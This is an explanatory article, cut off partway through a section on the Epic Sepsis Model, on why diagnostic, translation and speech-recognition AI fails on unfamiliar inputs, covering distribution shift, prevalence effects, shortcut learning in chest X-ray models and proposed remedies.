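# Why AI for Medical Diagnosis, Translation and Speech Transcription Fails on Unfamiliar Inputs, and How to Make It Reliable

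## What makes an input unlike the training data

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that diagnose disease, translate text or transcribe speech learn from scans paired with diagnoses, sentences paired with translations, or recordings paired with transcripts. They tend to work well on new inputs that resemble this training data. They can fail badly on inputs that do not, such as a scan from another make of machine, a text in a language with little written material online, or a recording with long silences. The wrong output often looks as confident and fluent as a correct one. Engineers call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution (OOD). The term needs care because an input can differ from the training data in several ways, and because AI systems also make many mistakes on familiar inputs.

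### How the systems work

A diagnostic classifier takes an input, such as a photograph of a retina, and computes a score between 0 and 1 for each diagnosis on a fixed list. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the scores fit the diagnoses that doctors or laboratory tests attached to the training images. When there are two possible answers, developers usually turn the score into a decision by setting a threshold, such as sending patients who score above 0.5 to a specialist. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but raises more false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. If the system is calibrated, about 80% of patients who score 0.8 have the disease.

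With a longer list, the usual rule is to take the diagnosis with the highest score. Since the scores normally sum to 1, this rule always selects a diagnosis, even when the photograph shows a disease that is not on the list or something unrelated, such as a dog.

A translation model writes its output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An encoder first turns the source sentence into a set of numbers, h. A decoder then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given h and the tokens it has already written:

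p_i = P(y_i | y_<i, h)

The software picks a likely token, adds it to the sentence and repeats until it reaches an end marker. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives this formula for a speech system, with one more term for instructions such as which task to perform. Most large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, have no separate encoder and treat the source text as the start of a text to continue. In both designs, each choice depends on the source and on what usually comes next in the target language. When the source resembles little in the training data, the software can still use those language patterns to produce smooth sentences. This is one way hallucination, or fluent output with no basis in the input, can occur.

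Modern speech recognisers work much like translation models, but take sound as input. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, a recogniser from OpenAI. Whisper cuts a recording into 30-second segments and measures the energy in 80 frequency bands, using 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart. An encoder processes these measurements, and a decoder writes the transcript token by token. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio that came with transcripts on the internet, and the model picked up conventions from those transcripts. Early versions wrote plausible but almost always wrong names for the speakers, because many online transcripts name the speaker, but 30 seconds of audio rarely contains enough information to identify them. Briefly training the model further on transcripts without speaker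 names fixed this.

### The training distribution and how it shifts

Write x for an input and y for its correct answer. The training distribution, p(x, y), is the relative frequency of each pairing of input and answer in the data from which a system learned. It factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how common an input is, and p(y | x) is how likely each answer is given that input. Similarly, p(y) is how common an answer is, and p(x | y) is how common each input is among cases with that answer.

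An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that appears rarely or never in the training distribution, so p(x) is zero or close to it. Distribution shift means that the cases a system meets in use, taken together, follow a different p(x, y) from the training data. Either can occur without the other. A single corrupted scan is an OOD input even if all the other scans that day resemble the training data. During an outbreak, the proportion of patients who are ill may change greatly even though every scan looks familiar.

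The kind of shift depends on which factor moves:

- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same.
- Prevalence shift, also called label shift: p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same.
- Concept shift: p(y | x) changes because the same input now has a different correct answer.

| | Diagnosis | Translation | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | A model trained on elderly patients meets younger ones | A model trained on news articles meets drug leaflets | A model trained on audiobooks meets talk in a noisy pub |
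| Prevalence shift | A disease becomes far more common in an outbreak | "Discharge" mostly meant leaving hospital in the training texts and mostly means fluid in a wound clinic's notes | Most training segments contained speech, but a night-time recording is nearly all silence |
| Concept shift | New guidelines attach a different diagnosis to the same findings | A term of abuse turns into slang for praise | A court wants every "um" kept, where the training transcripts left them out |

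The diagnostic examples come from *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades. The slang example comes from *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025). The silence example applies to Whisper because Radford and colleagues deliberately left some of the segments without speech out of its training data.

Covariate shift changes the inputs a model receives but not the correct answer for each input. It can still cause errors because real models learn the relation between inputs and answers, p(y | x), only where they have data. A model that had learned this relation perfectly for every possible input would be unaffected. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) points out that nothing guarantees performance on kinds of variation that the training set lacks.

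Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift can depend on what information the model receives. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a hypothetical model that learns to predict COVID-19 deaths from pre-vaccination data, then badly overestimates the risk once most people are vaccinated. This is covariate shift if the input includes vaccination status, because vaccinated patients are a new kind of input. Without that information, an identical patient record now carries a lower risk, so the change is concept shift.

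Several shifts can also occur at once. In one example from Castro and colleagues, a team trains a prostate cancer model on high-resolution scans of mostly young patients from a 3-tesla MRI scanner, then installs it in clinics with 1.5-tesla scanners and a different mix of ages. Both the images and the anatomy differ. The model may also have learned that image quality predicts cancer. This is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no dependable link to it. Castro and colleagues classify shifts into five types. One of them, which covers diseases that affect patients' bodies differently from one place to another, does not fit neatly into any of the three definitions.

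Identifying the type of shift matters because the remedies differ. For a change in prevalence, adjusting the scores is often enough. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that the same adjustment can make a system much worse if the cause is a new scanner. The two causes are hard to tell apart because they can change the spread of scores in the same way. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) shows that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate prevalence shift from covariate shift, so someone has to know how the cases came about. Roschewitz and colleagues do separate them in X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, but only by also assuming that prevalence was the cause if the difference disappears once they match the disease rates.

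### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a specialist clinic runs it on 1,000 patients, 20% of whom are ill. It correctly flags 180 of the 200 ill patients and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so 180 of its 260 positive results, or 69%, are correct.

Now a screening programme uses the same classifier on 1,000 people of whom 2% are ill. It flags 18 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are healthy. A positive result is right 18 times in 116, or 16% of the time. In general, by Bayes' rule:

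share of positives that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The model is the same, and ill and healthy patients look just as they did before. Accuracy, the share of all results that are right, is 90% in both places and gives no hint of trouble. What has changed is p(y | x) for every patient whose image leaves some doubt. (Concept shift changes p(y | x) too, but there the meaning of the diagnosis moves. Here only its frequency does.)

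Prevalence can differ more than this between real datasets. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of the 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 in a dataset from the company iCAD. With the 90% classifier above, 89% of positive results would be correct at Duke's prevalence and 76% at Emory's. At iCAD's prevalence, nearly all positive results would be correct, but only about 4% of negative results would be.

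Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect of changing class frequencies across 30 medical image tasks. They developed each model with balanced test data, then changed the mix until the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration got worse as the mix moved away from balance, and thresholds tuned on the development data were no longer the best. Without recalibration, accuracy on the new mix differed from the development figure by as much as 0.18 (on a scale from 0 to 1). The AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, stayed stable, as theory predicts. It does not depend on prevalence, so it is a poor way to detect this kind of shift. Developers do not seem to worry much about the problem. Of 53 papers that used the same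 datasets, Godau and colleagues found one that explicitly mentioned recalibration.

### When a failure is an OOD failure

When a model gets an unfamiliar input wrong, the unfamiliarity may not be the cause. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right. This set differs from the set of familiar inputs, since a model can handle an unusual scan correctly and get a routine one wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes errors that come from gaps in the data from errors that come from the model or its training, as when a vision system fails to learn one traffic sign despite high overall scores.

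A failure counts as an OOD failure when the same system, on the same measure, does worse on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. When the mix of cases shifts, the comparison is between the old mix and the new one, on a measure sensitive to the change. The difference should be larger than chance would explain and large enough to matter, preferably by a standard set in advance. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) requires a domain expert to choose, before the analysis begins, the smallest patient group and the smallest drop in performance worth reporting.

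In speech recognition, for example, wav2vec 2.0 had a word error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech, a collection of clearly read speech that it had trained on. (The word error rate is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken.) Radford and colleagues report that it averaged 29.3% on thirteen other English test sets. The rise is partly because those recordings are harder to transcribe. Whisper, a later recogniser that had not trained on any of these datasets, also scored 2.7% on LibriSpeech and averaged 12.8% on the other thirteen. The remaining gap of 16.5 points is better evidence that wav2vec 2.0 had learned from too narrow a range of speech. The models also differ in size, but that is unlikely to be the main reason, because the smallest Whisper, with a fortieth of the parameters of the largest, roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model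 on the other datasets.

Difficulty is the main thing that can make the test misleading. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a drop in performance into three parts, caused by more cases of a hard but familiar kind, a changed relation between inputs and answers, and cases that were rare or absent in training. Only the last is a failure on OOD inputs in the strict sense. The parts are easily confused. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* reports a considerable drop in performance on retinal photographs of insufficient quality, a class absent from the source data. Those images are new to the model, but their poor quality might make them hard for a doctor to read too.

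Azizmalayeri (2026), in *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, found the same pattern in hospital records, where predictions for intensive-care benchmarking and fall risk were worse for OOD patients. Poor results in a new hospital are easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model has memorised its training cases and does badly even on fresh ones from the same source. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* distinguishes the two problems, and a held-out test set from the original hospital will usually show which one is present.

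An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, sometimes imperceptibly, to make a model err. Such inputs rarely occur naturally, so they overlap with out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) classifies them as a form of covariate shift, while Guan and colleagues list them separately from OOD inputs. The difference matters greatly in practice because a hospital can estimate how often its new scanner will produce odd images, whereas an attacker chooses the worst case and adapts when the hospital responds.

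Unfairness overlaps with OOD failure more often. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging, describes work by Daneshjou and colleagues in which dermatology systems did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases. Further training on suitable images narrowed the gap, which suggests that unfamiliarity explained at least part of it. But a system can also treat a well-represented group unfairly. If doctors missed a disease in women for years, a model that learns from their diagnoses will miss it too, even on familiar images. A new scanner can also cause an OOD failure without unfairness, by degrading results equally for everyone. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* therefore measures fairness both on data that match the training set in population, disease mix and imaging method, and on data that do not.

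### Three hard cases

Whether a disease that appears only twice in the training data counts as OOD depends on the definition. Much of the research literature reserves the term for wholly new categories, and a classifier cannot name a disease that is missing from its list. According to the review of skin imaging, the best algorithm in a 2019 challenge fell from 82.0% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each diagnosis) on familiar data to 58.8% on more varied data, and diagnoses absent from training were among the hardest. Guan and colleagues define an anomaly as an input outside the support of the training distribution, meaning that the distribution gives it zero probability. Two examples would then be enough to make a disease familiar, which is hard to accept. The disease is OOD under the looser definition, which includes anything that appears in training "rarely or not at all".

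The looser definition fits the evidence better, since familiarity comes in degrees. Radford and colleagues found that, across languages, Whisper's word error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in training data, with no obvious point at which a language became familiar. Counts of training examples can also mislead. Whisper had 9,000 hours of translation data labeled as Welsh but still translated Welsh poorly, because most of the audio was actually English. For the rare disease, the comparative test would answer the question in principle, but a disease that is rare in the training data is usually rare in the test data too. If a system catches 7 of 10 test cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

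*A familiar image under a new diagnostic criterion.* Here the correct answer changes but the input is not OOD, which is called concept shift. Roschewitz and colleagues, for instance, use a common cut-off for diabetic eye disease, in which grades 2 to 4 call for referral and grades 0 and 1 do not. If a health service decided to refer from grade 1 upwards, every grade 1 photograph that a model had correctly passed would become a missed case. Comparing the model's answers with the old and new criteria on the same images would reveal the failure, but software that inspects only the images would find nothing unusual, because they would be unchanged. Castro and colleagues see no clear general remedy short of relabelling at least some of the data.

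When an LLM's training data are secret, nobody outside the company can directly check whether an input is OOD, because the term is defined relative to the training distribution. Even with open data, the distinction is unclear, and *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) attributes this to training on text from across the web. Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no typing errors, then adds some, so the errors should be new to the model. The experiment is well controlled, but its model and text are much simpler than those of a commercial LLM. *OODBench* (2026), a set of unusual images for models that read both pictures and text, estimates how much its material overlaps with the training data of open models. It finds little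 overlap and uses this result in its argument about closed models, which is valid only if the companies behind them collected similar data.

Frequency in public text is an easier proxy for familiarity. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicts that LLMs will do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal complexity, and worse again when the correct answer is an improbable string of words. If a model with undisclosed training data shows such a drop, the cause may be an OOD failure, but the drop doesn't prove it. A model can also look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its training data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes. Radford and colleagues suspected this of some commercial speech services, which may have trained on the public recordings used in the comparison. Testing on records that were created after training ended, or that never left a hospital's archive,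 avoids leaked test material. But these records may still resemble the training data. A discharge letter from last week, for example, can read like many older ones.

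## Diagnostic models that rely on the wrong features

Developers usually train a diagnostic model by minimising its average error on the training images. This is plain training, or empirical risk minimisation:

minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here θ stands for the model's internal numbers, f_θ(x_i) is its score for image i, y_i is the recorded diagnosis, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the diagnosis. The formula doesn't specify which features the model should use, so it can use any feature that lowers the average penalty, such as a shadow on the lung, a metal marker that technicians at one hospital place in the picture, or the texture left by one make of scanner. The marker and the texture are shortcuts if they predict the disease only because of where the training images came from.

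In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed that even simple linear classifiers can come to depend on a shortcut in tasks where the real signs are easy to learn. They traced this to two kinds of imbalance that a shortcut creates in the training data, one geometric and one statistical.

### A model that recognises only the hospital

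Suppose two hospitals send 1,000 X-rays each. At hospital A 30% of the patients have pneumonia, and at hospital B 3% do, so the pool contains 330 ill patients and 1,670 healthy ones. A model can detect only which hospital took each image, so it scores every image from A at 0.30 and every image from B at 0.03.

To find its AUROC, pair each ill patient with each healthy one, which makes 551,100 pairs. In 291,000 of them the ill patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, so the model ranks them correctly. In 21,000 it is the other way round. The remaining 239,100 pairs come from the same hospital and tie, and a tie counts as half:

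AUROC = (291,000 + 239,100 / 2) / 551,100 ≈ 0.745

Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than a coin toss.

Training still favours this model because recognising the hospital lowers the loss. A common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. A model that gives every patient the pooled rate of 16.5% has an average loss of 0.448. Recognising the hospital reduces this by about a sixth, to 0.373, without any information about the lungs.

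Using the hospital to predict pneumonia makes a model more accurate on the training data. If pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals, a patient with a given lung shadow has odds of pneumonia about 14 times as high at A as at B, and the best possible model for the pooled data would take that into account. This becomes a problem at a third hospital, which may have a scanner like A's and patients like B's.

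### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Pneumonia rates can differ widely between hospitals. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The recorded rate of pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. Sorting the NIH and Mount Sinai test images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for detecting pneumonia.

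The team then trained the same type of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and tested each version on patients it had not trained on. The AUROCs were:

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

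Much of the jointly trained model's score of 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart, which couldn't help it on images from Indiana. This mostly explains why its score fell to 0.815 there, rather than a loss of skill on unfamiliar images. The model scored only 0.733 within NIH and 0.805 within Mount Sinai, so it was never as good at telling ill patients from healthy ones as 0.931 suggests.

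Comparing two models on the same images gives better evidence of an OOD failure, because it holds the difficulty of the images constant. On Mount Sinai's X-rays, the model trained at NIH scored 0.695 and the model trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802. The gap was smaller on NIH's X-rays, where the Mount Sinai model scored 0.717 and the NIH model 0.750. Neither model did significantly worse on X-rays from Indiana than on those from its own hospital, but the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a considerable drop.

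Zech and colleagues also tested the cause directly. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of every set. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUROC on both, pooled | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
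| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model scored on familiar data. Its scores on the Indiana data tended to get worse, although the margins of error there overlap. This is strong evidence that the imbalance between hospitals inflated the scores on familiar data.

Removing the metal markers would not have solved the problem. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Using images from only one hospital does not remove the risk either. At Mount Sinai, a network could always distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards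 (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

Some shortcuts work at every hospital but are still dangerous. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so drains appear in many X-rays labelled with that diagnosis. A model that detects the drain instead of the collapsed lung could score well everywhere yet miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on two large public collections of X-rays when the test excluded images with drains.

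### COVID-19 and the letters on the film

Early in the pandemic, many research teams reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. The teams often took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly, a situation known as worst-case confounding.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt models that detect COVID-19 in X-rays to find out what the models relied on. Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, which other researchers had collected from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH. Models trained on this dataset did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half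 their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the first dataset produced a similar drop, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

A drop in performance can have causes other than a shortcut, so the team tested other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem. So did models tested with a stricter label, which counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. The second result made it unlikely that the drop was simply due to different definitions of "positive" in the two datasets.

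The researchers then took one X-ray from a COVID-positive patient and one from a COVID-negative patient, and swapped the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative patient and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive patient. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the odds. These are single examples, but they are direct evidence that these features affected the model's predictions, because nothing else in the image changed.

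DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of the disease. They also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either feature is related to COVID-19 in both settings, a model can use it to pass a test at a new hospital, so external validation does not catch every shortcut. The practical harm was probably small. DeGrave said that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test (Allen School, 2021). Several hospitals had installed one of the systems, COVID-Net, but perhaps only for research.

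### Does better accuracy carry over?

A more optimistic view is that shortcuts matter little in practice if models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data. Developers could then just keep improving accuracy on the data they have.

The best evidence for this comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, who trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They compared each model's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy on new data and found that the points fell close to a line:

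Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b, with a > 0

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. The line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data explained 99.6% of the variation between models on a new version of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Models could still lose accuracy on the new data, but those that were more accurate on familiar data usually remained more accurate than the others.

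Concluding from this result that shortcuts are rare requires several assumptions. One is that shifts in medical data affect models the way shifts in photographs do. That assumption failed in Miller and colleagues' own medical test, in which models had to detect tumours in slides of breast cancer tissue. Models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accurate at a new one. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove this variation.

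Another assumption is that the training labels are mostly right. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tested models on handwritten digits whose colour partly gave away the answer. When some training labels were wrong and the models fitted even those, models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on new data. When the labels were correct or training stopped early, models with higher accuracy on familiar data did better on new data, as is usual. Medical labels often contain errors because software commonly extracts them from doctors' reports, as it did for the NIH images. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that shortcuts can also turn the straight-line relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data into a moon-shaped curve.

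The argument also depends on average accuracy being what matters, which Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) challenge in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Their group at MIT, led by Marzyeh Ghassemi, trained 1,800 models to detect whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The models were trained on X-rays from four collections and tested on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Across all the new images, the models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on new data had a correlation of 0.86, much as Miller and colleagues would predict.

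The team then searched for a subset of the new images on which the relation reversed. Their method, OODSelect, gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to make the correlation as low as possible, with a penalty that keeps the subset at a chosen size. It found 55,000 chest X-rays, about three-quarters of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60. Models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on these X-rays, but their gains on the remaining images were large enough to hide this. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest cavity.

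In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Ghassemi says that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The percentages are the size of the largest subset in each dataset on which better models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. That subset made up 6% of a set of sketches, 25% and 40% of tissue slides from two hospitals, and 75% of chest X-rays. The quotation slightly overstates the result, because a negative correlation doesn't show that the best model came last on those images.

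A search through thousands of images might find a reversal by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. The reversal remained when the two groups used different types of network, though its strength changed. The chosen images were not just the hardest ones, because the correlation was close to zero on the images that models most often got wrong.

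Shortcuts may not have caused the whole reversal. If the new hospital recorded borderline X-rays as normal while the training hospitals recorded them as abnormal, the models that best matched the training hospitals would be wrong most often on those images, even if they relied only on the lungs. Normal X-rays made up 39% of the subset and 38% of the full set, which rules out a simple difference in prevalence but not a difference in labelling. Whatever the cause, a hospital that picks a model by its average accuracy could pick one that is worse for many of its patients.

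### Proposed cures and how well they work

Adding data from more hospitals helps only if it weakens the link between the shortcut and the diagnosis. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, pooling data from two hospitals with very different disease rates created a shortcut, while equal rates removed the gap in performance between familiar and new data. DeGrave and Janizek therefore advise, in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases. They found that better data made a sizeable difference, while the choice of network made very little. Careful data selection also seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset compiled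 by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

Balancing the training data may also reduce performance, however. Zech and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 0.732 in Indiana when trained on a balanced set and 0.815 when trained on the full, unbalanced pool. The margins of error overlap, but the full pool was several times larger, and the extra images may have helped more than the shortcut hurt.

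Developers can instead keep all the images and weight them. In the two-hospital example, counting each ill patient from B 5.5 times and each ill patient from A 0.55 times, with smaller adjustments for the healthy patients, gives both hospitals a pneumonia rate of 16.5%. Recognising the hospital then no longer lowers the average loss. But the 30 ill patients from B now carry half the weight of all the pneumonia cases, so a few odd images or wrong labels among them can have a large effect on training. Weighting could not help if B had sent no ill patients, as in the COVID-19 datasets.

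Developers can also use augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images, for example by changing their colours or contrast, so that these features stop predicting the diagnosis. In Miller and colleagues' tissue slides, where hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the samples, strong augmentation greatly reduced the variation at the new hospital but did not eliminate it. The method works best when developers can guess what the shortcut is, which is a serious limit if most regions of an X-ray reveal where it came from.

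*Minimising the worst group's error.* Plain training can accept terrible results for a small group in exchange for slightly better results for a large one. Group-robust training replaces the average over all patients with the average for whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

where n_g is the number of patients in group g. In the two-hospital example, the natural groups are ill and healthy patients at each hospital. The model that recognises only the hospital has an average loss of 0.373, but for ill patients at B the loss is 3.51, because the model gives each of them a 3% chance of pneumonia. A model that answers 50% for everyone has a loss of 0.693 in every group, so the new objective prefers it. No model can get below 0.693 in all four groups by using the hospital alone. It has to find something that separates ill from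 healthy patients within each hospital.

This makes the method attractive in theory, but someone has to identify the groups in advance, and the method will not protect any group they miss. It can also fail on small groups, because a large network can memorise 30 ill patients and bring their training loss close to zero without getting better at diagnosing the next one. If the model does badly on a group because the group's labels are wrong, the method will concentrate on fitting those labels.

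Some domain generalisation methods treat each hospital as a separate domain and try to learn only features that relate to the diagnosis in the same way in all of them. The idea is that a relation that holds at five hospitals will probably hold at a sixth. Many papers reported improvements from such methods, but their results were hard to compare because they used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing the final model. In its experiments, carefully implemented ordinary training without these methods matched or beat the best published results.

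Every method has settings to tune, so it matters how developers choose the final model. A developer who tunes the settings on data from the new hospital is using information that would not be available in a real installation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing the final model. Five years later, Salaudeen and colleagues still say the specialised methods have no consistent advantage over plain training.

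That is a good reason to distrust claims for any particular method, but it doesn't show that plain training is safe. DomainBed compares average accuracy, so a method that helped a hidden subset of patients and slightly hurt everyone else would look useless. Three of the datasets in which Salaudeen and colleagues found reversals also come from DomainBed.

Pretraining on millions of varied images might make a model less reliant on shortcuts, though early results were discouraging. The networks that Zech and DeGrave studied had been pretrained on ImageNet and still used shortcuts. In Miller and colleagues' tests on tissue slides, the same pretraining did not make results at a new hospital more predictable.

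Salaudeen and colleagues also tried newer models that learn from images and text together, without training them on these datasets. The reversals disappeared, and on the difficult chest X-rays, the correlation between accuracy on familiar and new data was 0.94. The team warns against taking this as proof of robustness, since the models may have trained on both sets of X-rays or on neither. Editing the suspected shortcut, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters on the film, would be a better test because it doesn't require knowing what a model trained on.

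## Diagnostic tools in new hospitals, on new equipment and for new patients

The chest X-ray experiments above mostly used research models. Products that hospitals buy have usually been tested more, so they might perform better in a new setting. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) looked for evidence on this in medical papers from January 1998 to January 2024. Software narrowed 296,499 papers on AI models to 510 about models with regulatory approval or in active clinical use, and the researchers checked the selection by hand. Only 171 of these papers gave enough detail about both the patients and the results. The researchers used those studies, which covered 209,772 patients, to compare models with clinicians on the same cases.

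| Where the test took place | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country or city where developers built the model | 82.9% | 77.3% | below 0.001 |
| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | 0.45 |

The models outperformed clinicians in familiar settings but not in unfamiliar ones. Clinicians did only one point worse in the second group of studies, so harder cases probably don't explain much of the nine-point drop for AI. However, the two rows come from different studies, with different products and diseases, so they are much weaker evidence than a test of one product in both settings.

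Chen and colleagues say that AI loses its advantage among under-represented patients but still performs about as well as clinicians. The evidence for this is weak in lower-middle-income countries, where the models scored 76.7% and the clinicians 82.2%. The difference was not statistically significant, but only about eight studies came from these countries, so a real deficit could easily have gone unnoticed. The review also defines a new setting by geography, so it counts a nearly identical hospital in the next city as new but a new scanner in the original hospital as familiar. Studies of single products are more informative about what goes wrong.

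### One sepsis model, many hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model. The model calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up weighted items from a patient's record, updates it every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when it passes a threshold. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the model.

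*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. Out of 1,000 hospitalisations, about 70 involved sepsis. The model raised 180 alerts and caught about 23 of these cases, so roughly one alert in eight was right.

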